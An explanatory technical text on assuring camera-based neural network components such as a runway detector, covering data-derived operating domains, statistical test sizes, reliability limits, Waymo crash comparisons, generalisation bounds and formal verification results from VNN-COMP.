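Experts sometimes can't state the ranges, let alone the dependencies, because the conditions are too complicated. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, also from DLR, reverse the usual order and derive the ODD from recordings. Each recorded condition gives nearby conditions a score, which is 1 at the record itself and falls towards 0 further away. For a new condition x, they combine the scores a₁, a₂ and so on from all records:

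a(x) = 1 − (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)…(1 − aₙ)

Two records that give scores of 0.6 and 0.5 produce a combined score of 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. The condition belongs to the ODD if the combined score reaches a threshold. The researchers used held-out records to set the threshold so that it wrongly excludes at most a chosen share of genuine conditions.

This method follows the data more closely than the smallest convex shape around all the records, which fills in any hole in the middle. In one test on VerticalCAS data, the researchers left out a region they had declared outside the domain. The convex shape wrongly accepted 54.7 per cent of new points from that region, compared with 4.2 per cent for their method. When they supplied examples from the region as forbidden, their method's error fell to 0.55 per cent.

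They could also compare the derived domain with the true ODD, which is known for this system. Almost everything the derived domain accepted was inside the true ODD. But with a permitted exclusion rate of 10 per cent, it accepted only 59 per cent of the test points inside the true ODD, and the figure was 46 per cent for a companion system that gives horizontal advice. The 10 per cent rate applies to conditions like the recorded ones, and the recordings did not cover large parts of the true ODD.

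A gap of this kind is inconvenient, but defining the ODD by whatever data were collected is dangerous. Suppose a company films 5,000 approaches and derives the detector's ODD from them. If some took place in haze too thick for safe guidance, the ODD will include that haze. If no aircraft landed on wet concrete, the ODD will exclude it, even though customers will land on it. If the same recordings also supply the test images, the detector will appear to cover its domain completely, because the domain was derived from those recordings. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that their method identifies where data are dense, not where operation is safe, and they offer it as a supplement to expert judgement. Cappi and colleagues also let their data shape the ODD when they ruled out bad weather, but they wrote the limit down, so a system designer could object. A domain derived from data should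 also be written down, and someone should compare it with the intended use and explain every difference.

### Requirements when nobody can write the right answer as a formula

The ODD defines which images are in scope, and the engineers also need to know the correct output for each one. A few components have a complete specification, which gives the correct output for every input, but no formula computes the edges of a runway from the pixels of a landing photograph.

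The usual substitute is a set of labelled examples, which takes more decisions than it seems. People can mark a runway by its contour, its painted lines or its corners. Cappi and colleagues chose the pixel positions of the four corners because these work for any image and for several types of network, although they become unreliable if something hides a corner. The labelling instructions are effectively part of the specification. If one person places the near edge at the start of the asphalt and another at the painted threshold, the detector has no consistent right answer to learn. A program can calculate the corners in generated images from the known position of the camera, but a person has to mark them in real footage.

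No outline will match the label exactly, so the requirement needs a tolerance. For detectors that draw a box around an object, engineers often use intersection over union, which is the area the predicted and correct boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If a box of 100 by 100 pixels is 20 pixels too far to the right, the two boxes share 8,000 pixels and cover 12,000, for a score of 0.67. That score passes the common minimum of 0.5 but fails the minimum of 0.7 that Dario and colleagues chose for runway detection.

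The tolerance should be based on how much error the guidance software can handle. In a simple camera model, a runway of width W at distance d appears w = fW/d pixels wide, where f is a constant of the camera. If f is 2,000 pixels, a 45 m runway is 30 pixels wide at 3 km and 300 pixels wide at 300 m. An error of three pixels corresponds to 4.5 m at the far end of the ODD and 45 cm at the near end. A single limit in pixels would therefore be too loose far away or needlessly strict close up.

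Engineers can also test without knowing the right answer by using metamorphic relations, which are known links between the outputs for related inputs. If a tester mirrors an image 1,920 pixels wide, a corner that the detector placed 700 pixels from the left should move to 1,220 pixels from the left. If the tester darkens the image slightly, the outline should not move. The camera model also implies that apparent width times distance should stay constant during a single approach, so an outline 45 pixels wide at 2 km should be 90 pixels wide at 1 km. These tests don't require labels, so engineers can easily run them on thousands of images.

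A detector can satisfy such relations and still be useless. For example, a detector that never finds a runway passes the mirror and darkness tests. The distance relation would expose a detector that always draws the same outline, but not one that consistently follows a road beside the runway. Relations therefore catch inconsistency, but labelled examples are needed to catch some consistent mistakes. A relation can also be wrong. Mirroring an image reverses the numbers on the runway, which never happens in real flight.

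It is also unclear how far a relation should extend, since an image that is darkened enough becomes black. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, set the limit by experiment. About 2,000 people saw images for a fifth of a second each and decided whether each one contained a car. The researchers had altered some of the images in eight ways, such as adding frost, blur or noise. They scored the visible change in each from 0 to 1 and looked for the score at which people began to do noticeably worse.

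This gave two kinds of requirement. The first is that the component must be right as often on altered images as on the originals, up to the point where people's accuracy drops, which was 0.84 for frost. The second is that it must keep giving the same answer, up to the point where people start changing theirs, which was 0.91 for frost. The second kind is a metamorphic relation with a measured limit, and it needs no labels for the test images. None of 13 image classifiers met the requirements with 95 per cent confidence, though some failed narrowly. The accuracy of ResNet50, a widely used network, dropped from 99.57 to 99.07 per cent under frost.

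The idea suits the runway detector well because the detector takes over a task that pilots do by eye. But the numbers would not carry over to runways. Hu and colleagues found a limit for frost of 0.84 on one set of images and 0.61 on a second set with lower resolution. The company would therefore have to repeat the experiment with runways, and preferably with pilots, who also look for longer than a fifth of a second. The engineers also need an absolute figure for accuracy, because an inaccurate network can meet a relative requirement. In a small example from the researchers, a network meets the first requirement although it is right on only a third of the original images and a third of the brightened ones.

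### Common faults

A missing parameter tends to show up as a group of failures that the parameters in the table don't explain. Suppose the detector works at most airports but fails at six, all within the ODD, and an engineer notices that all six have new asphalt without tyre marks. Cappi and colleagues list tyre marks among the clues that people may use without realising it, and want a detector to work without them. Kaakai and colleagues call data like this a novelty, meaning that it lies inside the ODD as written but would have been outside if the people who wrote it had known about one more parameter. The engineers can then add a row for tyre marks or retrain the detector to handle runways without them.

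A limit can also be too narrow for the real use. In the take-off example, the ODD allows speeds up to Mach 0.4, which heavy cargo aircraft often exceed. Either the designers meant to exclude cargo aircraft, or they forgot a requirement and will discover the omission when an operator flies one.

A table of operating conditions can't list everything, so it needs a rule for whatever is missing. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (Felske, Redenius and colleagues, 2025) describes two options in ASAM OpenODD, a format from the car industry. In restrictive mode, anything unlisted is outside the domain, and in permissive mode it is inside. Restrictive mode would exclude almost every real image, even though it sounds safer, because almost every image contains something that nobody listed. Engineers can choose the mode separately for each attribute, which is more practical.

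Vague limits cause trouble much earlier. If the table required "good visibility", two testers would sort the same hazy images differently, and nobody could work out which part of the domain the tests had covered. A simple check is to have two people independently mark a hundred images as inside or outside the domain and discuss each disagreement.

A target that applies only to the average can hide a serious weakness. The airport-sign detector described earlier had such a target. Suppose the runway detector misses a quarter of low-sun images and no others. In the table's mix, 4 per cent of images have a low sun, so the detector scores 99 per cent. At a northern airport in winter, the share might be 40 per cent, and the detector would miss one image in ten while still operating within its ODD. Engineers can prevent this by setting a minimum score for each important condition as well as an overall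 minimum. They should also limit how many misses may occur in a row, because the guidance code tolerates a gap of only one image. Pilots would lose guidance during a run of ten misses, though they would not notice the same number scattered over a thousand images.

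## Testing on samples from the operating domain

Engineers can use a domain table and a tolerance to judge the detector's outline on any one image. They can't test every possible image, so they test a sample and use the results to estimate how the detector performs on the rest.

The engineers keep this sample, the held-out test set, out of training. A network can reach a low loss on its training images partly by memorising them, so its score on those images usually overstates its performance on new ones. A held-out test supports a claim about the failure rate on new images drawn the same way as the test images. If the engineers sampled at random from the expected mix in the domain table, the claim applies to that mix, but it may not hold if the mix changes.

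### From a clean test to a failure rate

Suppose an outline fails if its intersection over union with the label is below 0.7. Let p be the detector's true failure rate, which nobody knows. A randomly chosen image passes with probability 1 − p, so n independent images all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The engineers look for the failure rate at which a clean test would have only a 5 per cent chance:

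(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

A clean test would be even less likely at any higher failure rate, so if all n images pass, the engineers can claim with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below this value. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln(0.05) is close to −3, so the bound is approximately 3/n.

To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, testers need ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.999, or 2,995 images with no failures. The approximation 3 ÷ 0.001 gives 3,000. The formula doesn't include the number of weights or the number of possible images, so the same test would work for a small hand-written program.

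The 95 per cent describes the test procedure. A detector that fails on exactly 1 image in 1,000 would pass such a test about one time in twenty. The 95 per cent is not the probability that the detector is good enough, which would also depend on what the engineers knew beforehand.

A clean test is also hard on good detectors. One that fails on 1 image in 2,000, half the permitted rate, would get through 2,995 images without a failure only 22 per cent of the time. The company may therefore prefer a longer test that tolerates some failures. If it allows one, the condition becomes

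(1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05

and for 1 in 1,000 the test needs about 4,750 images. Allowing two failures raises this to about 6,300.

The engineers have to choose the test plan before they start. Suppose they aim for 2,995 images without a failure, see one failure and then extend the test to 4,750 images. A detector with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 now has two ways to pass, so its chance of passing rises from 5 to about 7.6 per cent. The company could then claim only about 92 per cent confidence.

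### A bound for each condition

An overall bound on the failure rate can hide poor performance in one part of the domain, as an average score can. In the domain table, 4 per cent of images have a low sun, so a random sample of 2,995 contains about 120 of them. If the detector passes on all 120, the engineers can claim only that it fails on fewer than about 2.5 per cent of low-sun images.

Suppose the company splits the domain into eight cells: near or far, hazy or clear, and dry or wet. To show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 in every cell, it needs 2,995 images without a failure in each, or 23,960 in total. Each of the eight claims still has its own chance of being wrong. For 95 per cent confidence that all eight are true, the company can divide the 5 per cent chance of error equally among them, which raises the requirement to 5,073 images per cell, or about 40,600 in total.

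Applying the simpler standard to all 1,080 combinations in the domain table would take more than 3.2 million images. Engineers could reasonably reserve this standard for the combinations where a failure would do the most harm or where they have reason to expect one.

### Which images count as independent cases

An aircraft flying at 70 metres per second covers the distance from 3 km to 300 m in about 39 seconds. A camera that takes 30 images a second records about 1,160 images in that time, so three approaches produce more than the 2,995 that the company needs. But consecutive images show the same runway in the same light, so if the detector works on one, it will probably work on the next. If each approach counts as one case, the company has three cases without a failure, which shows with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 63 per cent of approaches contain a failure.

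The truth usually lies between these extremes. With m frames per approach and a correlation of ρ between failures in the same approach, n frames are worth roughly

n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent images. Even a correlation of 0.1 would reduce the 3,480 frames to about 30. The safest choice is to treat each approach as one case, or to pick one random frame from each. Airports cause the same problem on a larger scale. If the company films 2,995 approaches at 20 airports, it has good evidence about those 20 and much less about the next one. Engineers should also put whole approaches, and preferably whole airports, into either the training set or the test set. Otherwise the detector may meet near-copies of its training images in the test.

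Wrong labels can hide failures. If the detector and the person who labelled the test images both mistake a taxiway for the runway, the test will record a pass. When the labels hide a share h of the real failures, the upper bound on the failure rate after n images with no recorded failures grows from about 3/n to about 3/(n(1 − h)). If they hide one in five, 2,995 such images support a bound of 1 in 800 instead of 1 in 1,000.

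Wrong labels can also make correct outputs look like failures. If 1 per cent of the labels are badly wrong, about 30 of the 2,995 images will appear to fail even with a perfect detector. Engineers will recheck the apparent failures, but if they recheck only those, their corrections can only raise the score, so they should also relabel a random sample of the passes.

Reusing a test set also weakens the claim, though less visibly. Suppose a team trains 20 versions of the detector, each with a true failure rate of 1 image in 1,000. If their failures are unrelated, the chance that at least one version passes a 2,995-image test is about 64 per cent. The team can correct for 20 attempts by dividing the 5 per cent by 20, which raises the requirement to 5,989 images. This correction works only if the team learns nothing from each attempt except whether the version passed. Once engineers look at the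 failed images and collect similar ones for training, they need a new test set.

A test on simulated images supports a claim about simulated images, not necessarily about real ones. Suppose the detector passes a million generated images and 300 real ones. The real images alone support the claim that its failure rate is below 1 per cent. Claiming a lower rate requires an argument that the detector fails on real images no more often than on generated ones, and 300 real images are too few to confirm this to within 1 in 1,000. Simulation is still very useful for conditions that pilots rarely meet, and a failure in a realistic simulated image is worth investigating even when there are few real images.

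### Rare catastrophic failures

Filming a few thousand approaches is expensive but feasible. Testing this way is infeasible for failures that would destroy an aircraft, which civil aviation commonly requires to occur less than once in 10⁹ hours. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains why this figure isn't excessive. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. If failures occur at a constant rate λ, the chance of none in T hours is e^(−λT), so a failure-free test has to last about 3/λ hours to bring that chance down to 5 per cent. For a rate of one failure in 10⁹ hours, the test would take three billion hours, or about 340,000 years.

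In the same year, Butler and Finelli calculated how long testers would wait for a first failure in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a 10-hour flight runs for 10¹⁰ hours on average before it fails. The expected wait is 1.14 million years with one copy on test, and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

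Testers can sometimes shorten a test by running software faster than real time. This helps for a system that receives one input a day, but a flight control program may receive ten a second, and to meet the requirement it can fail on no more than about 3 in 10¹⁵ of them. Even computers that checked a billion inputs a day would have to run for about 3,000 years without a failure to show that the failure rate is that low.

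Another option is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In one program that Butler and Finelli analysed, the failure rate per input fell from 98 per cent to 0.08 per cent as programmers removed the first six bugs. If the trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and the last would take about 340,000 years to appear. Littlewood and Strigini add that a repair can introduce a new fault, so confidence in the repaired program has to come partly from running it again. The same applies to a retrained network.

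Redundancy can make system failures much rarer if the redundant programs fail independently. If three such programs vote on each output, and each fails once in a million runs, two or more will fail together only about three times in 10¹² runs. But Butler and Finelli point out that testers can't confirm independence at this level without the tests they hoped to avoid. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 separately written versions of a program processed a million inputs, and they failed together far more often than independence would predict.

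Some inputs are harder than others. Suppose low-sun images make up 4 per cent of the mix, and two runway detectors each fail on 10 per cent of them and on no other images. If the detectors fail independently within that group, both fail on 1 per cent of low-sun images, or 0.04 per cent of the whole mix. Multiplying their overall failure rates of 0.4 per cent gives 0.0016 per cent, which is 25 times too low.

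In *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Peleska, Brüning and colleagues (2023) calculate that camera-based obstacle detection on driverless freight trains could achieve a hazard rate below one in 10⁷ hours at speeds of up to 120 km/h. Their design uses three subsystems with two channels each, and the train falls back to a safe state unless all three subsystems agree. This makes a missed obstacle much less likely, but the calculated rate assumes that the channels fail independently, and fog could obscure every camera's view at once.

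Hand-written software faces the same limit. Littlewood and Strigini quote a draft of the aviation software standard DO-178B, which states that methods for estimating the probability of software errors "do not yield results in which confidence can be placed" to the necessary level. The standard therefore sets no required probability and relies on reviews, traceability and structural coverage. A neural network in a critical role has the same shortage of test evidence, and several of these checks don't work on it.

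The limit isn't the same for every system. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, and that following a standard alone may then miss chances to reduce risk. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, deny ever proposing a fixed numerical limit. They write that faster computers had by then made much longer tests feasible, and that doubts had shifted to whether testers could trust the test equipment and the method for judging outputs. For the runway detector, that method is comparing outputs with the labels.

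Designers can also arrange the system so that its software doesn't have to be as reliable. British nuclear guidelines from the early 1990s did not allow the assumption that safety-critical software fails on fewer than 1 in 10,000 demands, so plants also needed separate protection. About 30,000 realistic test demands without a failure would support that figure. Similarly, if the pilot and an independent landing aid can catch the runway detector's mistakes, the detector may only need to meet a reliability target that the company can afford to test.

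### 275 million miles

The best-known calculation of this kind is about self-driving cars. In 2016, two researchers at the RAND Corporation, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, asked how far such cars would have to drive to show that they cause no more deaths than human drivers. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, or 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ per mile. With each mile as one case, the zero-failure formula gives

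n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − 1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 3.00 ÷ (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover the required distance. A single death during the test would raise that distance to about 435 million miles.

To estimate the same death rate to within 20 per cent, testers would have to observe about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles. If the cars really were 20 per cent safer than people, testers would need 11 billion miles for an 80 per cent chance of demonstrating it. Injuries are more common, so 3.9 million miles without one would be enough to show that the cars do no worse than the human rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish the cars' safety by test-driving alone before selling them.

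Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. That is close to 275 million, but the company's record is a different measure, which compares its crash rates with those of human drivers in the same areas, regardless of who was at fault.

| Outcome | Waymo, crashes per million miles | Human benchmark |
|---|---|---|
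| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 |

The last row corresponds to about 3 crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance. With 3 crashes observed, the 95 per cent upper bound on Waymo's rate is about 0.03 per million miles, a seventh of the human rate. This is strong evidence that Waymo's cars have been in far fewer serious crashes than the average driver in those places.

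Waymo's comparison doesn't establish a death rate, because it counts deaths together with serious injuries. Even 271.3 million miles without a death would fall slightly short of Kalra and Paddock's standard. Their benchmark also covers all vehicles on all American roads, whereas Waymo's covers only passenger vehicles on local streets. Waymo's cities have little snow, and the company can't yet adjust the comparison for time of day. People also don't report every crash to the police. Waymo corrects for this in the row for any injury but not in the other two, so those two probably understate its advantage.

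The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body, checked an earlier part of the record, covering about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 (*Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). The researchers removed duplicate reports and incidents too minor for a person to report to the police, which left 64 crashes. Waymo's crash rate was 68 per cent lower than that of human drivers overall. It was 76 per cent lower in Phoenix and 35 per cent lower in San Francisco, but 4 per cent higher in Austin, where the sample was small. The researchers couldn't calculate rates for Waymo's competitors because only Waymo had published its mileage.

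Waymo collected these miles largely by carrying passengers, after it had decided that the cars were safe enough to release. Its record therefore doesn't refute Kalra and Paddock, who were concerned with evidence before release. The record also covers the whole service over several years, including sensors, maps and successive software releases, so someone verifying one of the networks inside the car can't infer that network's failure rate from the number of crashes.

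### How much earlier evidence can add

Companies usually know something about a component before they test it, and Bayesian statistics lets them include that earlier evidence. Engineers express what they believe about the failure rate before the test as a probability distribution, called the prior, and update it with the results.

If they consider every failure rate from 0 to 1 equally likely, they need 2,994 clean images, almost the same number as before, to be 95 per cent sure that the runway detector fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000. If they judge that tests of a very similar detector are worth 1,000 clean images, they need only 1,994 new ones.

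A more optimistic prior reduces the required number of test images much further. Suppose an engineer believes there is a 50 per cent chance that the detector never fails, and otherwise considers all failure rates equally likely. After just 18 clean images, the engineer would be 95 per cent sure. Nearly all of that confidence comes from assuming that the detector may well be perfect, and nobody could justify that assumption for a network that finds runways in photographs.

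Littlewood and Strigini found the same pattern in their 1993 paper. In their example, a program has run for 1,000 hours without failure, and an observer wants to conclude that it has an even chance of running for another million. Under one prior that leads to this conclusion, the observer must have put the chance of a million failure-free hours at 46 per cent before the test, which raised it to only 50 per cent. An observer who starts with no particular belief, as the paper defines this, can expect an even chance of another 1,000 hours without failure.

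A good record with earlier products is limited evidence that a new one will succeed. If a development method has succeeded in all of n earlier projects, and the engineers began with no view about it, the probability that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes give 92 per cent, assuming the new project resembles the old ones. When the company has relevant data, a prior can reasonably reduce the amount of testing needed, but an assessor should also ask to see the result under a more sceptical prior.

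### Bounds from learning theory

The training images are another source of evidence, and there are usually many more of them than test images. Learning theorists have worked out what good performance on training data implies about performance on new data. They call the difference in performance the generalisation gap, and an upper limit on it a generalisation bound.

The simplest bound extends the zero-failure formula. A network chosen before anyone saw the images, with a failure rate above ε, would get n of them all right with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is less than e^(−εn). But training picks one network out of M possible ones because it does well on these images. The chance that any bad network among the M gets them all right is at most M × e^(−εn). Setting this equal to δ, the accepted chance of a wrong claim, gives

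ε = (ln M + ln(1/δ)) ÷ n

With one possible network and δ = 0.05, this is 3/n again. The ln M term accounts for using the same images both to choose the network and to evaluate it.

For large networks, ln M is very large. A network with a million weights of 32 bits each has 2^32,000,000 possible settings, so ln M is about 22 million. With 100,000 training images, the bound on the failure rate is about 222, which is true but useless because no failure rate can exceed 1. A bound of 1 in 1,000 would take about 22 billion images. For a network with 1,000 weights of 8 bits each, the same 100,000 images give a bound of about 5.5 per cent.

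Large networks often do well on new images anyway. The bound is loose because it allows for every possible setting of the weights, including those that training would almost never reach. Theorists can tighten it by choosing a prior before seeing the data. They assign each possible network f a number P(f), with these numbers adding up to at most 1, and replace ln M with ln(1/P(f)). If a compression scheme chosen in advance can describe the trained network in 10,000 bits, the bound for 100,000 images falls to about 7 per cent. A badly chosen prior only loosens this bound, whereas it can make the Bayesian claim false.

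Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues tried several more refined bounds on aviation tasks in *MLEAP*, a research project for EASA that ended in 2024. Some gave precise limits on the generalisation gap for moderately sized networks, but the results for deep networks were inconclusive. The researchers also warn that some measures based on the size of the weights correlate negatively with generalisation, so a network with a better value can generalise worse. They recommend adding statistical tests, simulation and analysis of individual errors.

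For the runway detector, the 2,995 held-out images are much more informative than any such bound on its training data. Bounds are more useful when a network is small and new examples are very hard to obtain. Both methods assume that future images come from the same source as the ones the engineers used.

### Searching for failures

Random sampling is a poor way to find rare faults. Suppose the detector fails only when low sun, a steep approach and pale concrete occur together, as they do in 1 in 100,000 images. A test of 2,995 random images has a 3 per cent chance of including at least one of them. The engineers would need about 300,000 images for a 95 per cent chance.

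In search-based testing, testers instead use each result to choose the next input. They might start with 50 simulated approaches and score each by how closely the detector's outline matches the true one. They keep the approaches with the worst scores, slightly change the sun's height or the approach angle, and test again. If the outlines get gradually worse near the fault, the search may find it within a few hundred images. If the detector works perfectly right up to the edge of the fault, the scores don't show which changes lead toward it, and the search does little better than chance. DeepXplore, described earlier, searches in a similar way.

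A search for failures doesn't give a failure rate, because its images aren't a random sample of the domain. Fifty failures may all come from a combination of conditions that pilots never meet, and the 3/n rule doesn't apply when a search finds none.

Engineers can test more heavily in difficult conditions and still get a valid estimate of the overall failure rate if they know how much they have changed the proportions. If they raise the share of low-sun images from 4 to 50 per cent, each low-sun failure should count as 0.04 ÷ 0.5 = 0.08 of a failure. Testing this way can greatly reduce the number of images needed. If the detector could fail only in low sun, an overall failure rate below 1 in 1,000 would require a low-sun rate below 2.5 per cent, and 119 low-sun images without a failure would show that. But the company would need good evidence that the detector does not fail on the other 96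 per cent of images, and a search that found failures only in low sun is weak evidence of this.

Peleska and colleagues propose using the network's internal structure to guide sampling. They divide the possible images into classes according to how the network processes them, and use these classes in a statistical test that gives an upper confidence limit on the remaining errors. They consider this essential for showing that the tests cover the network thoroughly. Unlike a neuron coverage score, their result depends on whether the outputs are correct. For a large vision network, the main difficulty will probably be obtaining enough realistic images in every class.

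Search and random sampling work best in that order. The runway detector's engineers could first search for failures, retrain on the ones they find, and repeat until new failures become rare. They would then freeze the weights and randomly draw 2,995 approaches that they had not used for training or the search.

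## Proving properties of a network mathematically

However many approaches the engineers test, the detector may still fail on an image that none of them contained. A proof can rule this out for a defined set of inputs. The engineers give a program called a verifier a trained network f, a set P of permitted inputs and a condition Q on the output. The verifier then has to prove that

for every input x in P, the output f(x) satisfies Q

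or find a counterexample, which is an input in P whose output violates Q. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, state the task in this form. It resembles the general theorem given by Russell and colleagues, but P and Q are only about the numbers that enter and leave one network.

### A network small enough to check by hand

Suppose a network has two inputs, x1 and x2, each between 0 and 1, and its output is

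y = ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − x1)

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The engineers want to prove that y is at most 1.5. They could try pairs of inputs, such as 0.2 and 0.9, which give 0.7, but they would never get through all of them.

Interval arithmetic handles all the pairs at once by tracking only the smallest and largest value that each quantity could have. The difference x1 − x2 lies between −1 and 1, so the first ReLU outputs something between 0 and 1. The same goes for the second, so y lies between 0 and 2. Since 2 is more than 1.5, the method neither proves the property nor finds a counterexample. For y to reach 2, x1 would have to be both 1 more than x2 and 1 less than x2, which is impossible. Interval arithmetic doesn't rule this out because it bounds each unit separately, ignoring that they share their inputs.

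Splitting the problem into two cases restores the connection. If x1 is at least x2, the second unit outputs zero and y = x1 − x2, which is at most 1. If x1 is less than x2, the first unit outputs zero and y = x2 − x1, which is also at most 1. The two cases cover every input, so together they prove the property. The bound of 1 is exact, because the inputs 1 and 0 reach it.

### Bounds, cases and constraints

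Interval arithmetic is the simplest form of bound propagation, in which a verifier carries limits through the network layer by layer. It is fast, but the limits usually get looser with each layer. Better versions carry a linear formula in the inputs instead of two numbers. If a unit's sum z can range from a negative number l to a positive number u, a straight line lies above the ReLU over that whole range:

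ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l) ÷ (u − l)

In the example, l = −1 and u = 1, so each unit outputs at most (z + 1)/2. Adding the two upper bounds gives (x1 − x2 + 1)/2 + (x2 − x1 + 1)/2. The inputs cancel, leaving 1, so this method proves the property without splitting.

Linear bounds are often too loose as well. Suppose the second unit computes ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) instead. The two lines now add up to x1 + 0.5, which can reach 1.5, although the true maximum of y is still 1. To prove a limit of 1.2, the verifier has to split the inputs into cases. Where x1 is at most x2, the first unit is off and the second outputs at most 1, which is within the limit. Where x1 is at least x2, the bound is still 1.5, so the verifier splits again on whether the second unit is on. With both units on, y = 2x1 − 1, and with only the first on, y = x1 − x2. Neither can exceed 1, so the limit holds for all inputs.

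This procedure is called branch and bound. The verifier computes a bound, stops if the bound is good enough, and otherwise splits the problem and repeats. In the example, the verifier needed three cases instead of all four on/off patterns. If a unit's sum can't change sign anywhere in P, the verifier never has to split on that unit. But if n units can switch, it may need up to 2ⁿ cases.

A constraint solver approaches the same problem from the other side, by looking for a counterexample until it has excluded every possibility. Each unit becomes a few inequalities. For a unit with sum z and output r, the solver adds a variable a that must be 0 or 1:

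r ≥ 0,  r ≥ z,  r ≤ u × a,  r ≤ z − l × (1 − a)

If a is 1, these inequalities force r to equal z, and if a is 0, they force r to be zero. The engineers then add the opposite of the property they want to prove. To prove that y is at most 1.5, for example, they add y > 1.5. If the solver shows that no values satisfy all the inequalities, the property holds. Some solvers also use the contradictions they find to rule out other cases. Once such a solver finds that units 4 and 9 can't both be on, it skips every remaining case in which they are.

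A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if, given enough time and memory, it always finds either a proof or a counterexample. Interval arithmetic alone is sound but incomplete, as the failed attempt at 1.5 shows. Branch and bound on a ReLU network is both sound and complete, at least with exact arithmetic. Soundness matters more to someone relying on the result, because an unsound verifier can produce a false proof, while an incomplete one may just leave a question open.

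### Reluplex and the collision-avoidance networks

In 2017, Katz, Barrett and colleagues presented Reluplex, a constraint solver that made proofs possible for networks of a few hundred units. It extended the simplex method, a standard way to solve systems of linear inequalities. Reluplex let a unit's values temporarily break the ReLU rule, repaired them one unit at a time, and split the problem into cases only when the repairs kept failing. Katz and colleagues also showed that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every network.

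"Reluplex: An Efficient SMT Solver for Verifying Deep Neural Networks" tests its method on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft in which 45 small networks stand in for a very large lookup table. Each network has 300 ReLU units and five inputs that describe the positions and speeds of two aircraft. It chooses among five pieces of advice: four turns and "clear of conflict". The paper checks ten properties, one of which requires that the network never advise "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. The checks took from seconds to days, and some did not finish.

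The same properties are now a routine benchmark. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes 186 combinations of a property and a network, each with a time limit of 116 seconds. Three verifiers settled all of them, proving the property in 139 cases and finding a counterexample in the other 47, about a quarter. The winning tool needed only about two seconds for many of the combinations. Each proof covers a whole region of possible encounters, which is feasible because the networks have only five physical inputs.

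### Two years of VNN-COMP

Researchers have held VNN-COMP every year since 2020. The organisers run all the tools on cloud computers of equal cost. A task, called an instance, consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong answer.

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams entered in 2025 and one withdrew. The main track had 16 benchmarks with 2,699 instances, and an extended track had nine more. In 2026, 11 teams entered 13 tools, and the main track grew to 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances. The table covers the tools from 2025 and the runner-up of 2026.

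| Tool | Solved, 2025 | Wrong, 2025 (strict / tolerant check) | Solved, 2026 | Wrong, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 95% | 0 / 0 | 94% | 1 |
| Vibecheck | did not enter | – | 92% | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 90% | 5 / 17 | 78% | 94 |
| PyRAT | 78% | 0 / 2 | 79% | 0 |
| CORA | 69% | 2 / 20 | 53% | 1 |
| nnenum | 59% | 0 / 0 | 41% | 58 |
| SobolBox | 53% | 55 / 437 | 17% | 2 |
| NNV | 41% | 0 / 19 | 59% | 0 |

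α,β-CROWN won both years by combining linear bounds with branch and bound on a graphics processor. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry in 2026, searched for counterexamples and computed bounds but never split into cases. It solved 46 per cent of the instances, so the easy methods already go a long way on this selection of problems.

The percentages depend on that selection. The teams vote on which benchmarks enter the main track, and many come from the teams. In 2026, one benchmark with 1,080 sentence-classification instances made up almost a third of the main track, and α,β-CROWN solved every instance. Without that benchmark, the tool's share of solved instances drops from 94 to 91 per cent.

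Most of the wrong answers in 2025 came from SobolBox, which estimates the range of outputs by sampling inputs and can therefore miss the worst output. Its developer describes its positive results as high-confidence but unsound. In 2026, Agate produced the most wrong answers, 955. It was unfinished, and a late bug had made it output invalid counterexamples. The published counts combine invalid counterexamples, which are easy to expose by running the network on them, with false proofs, which can go unnoticed.

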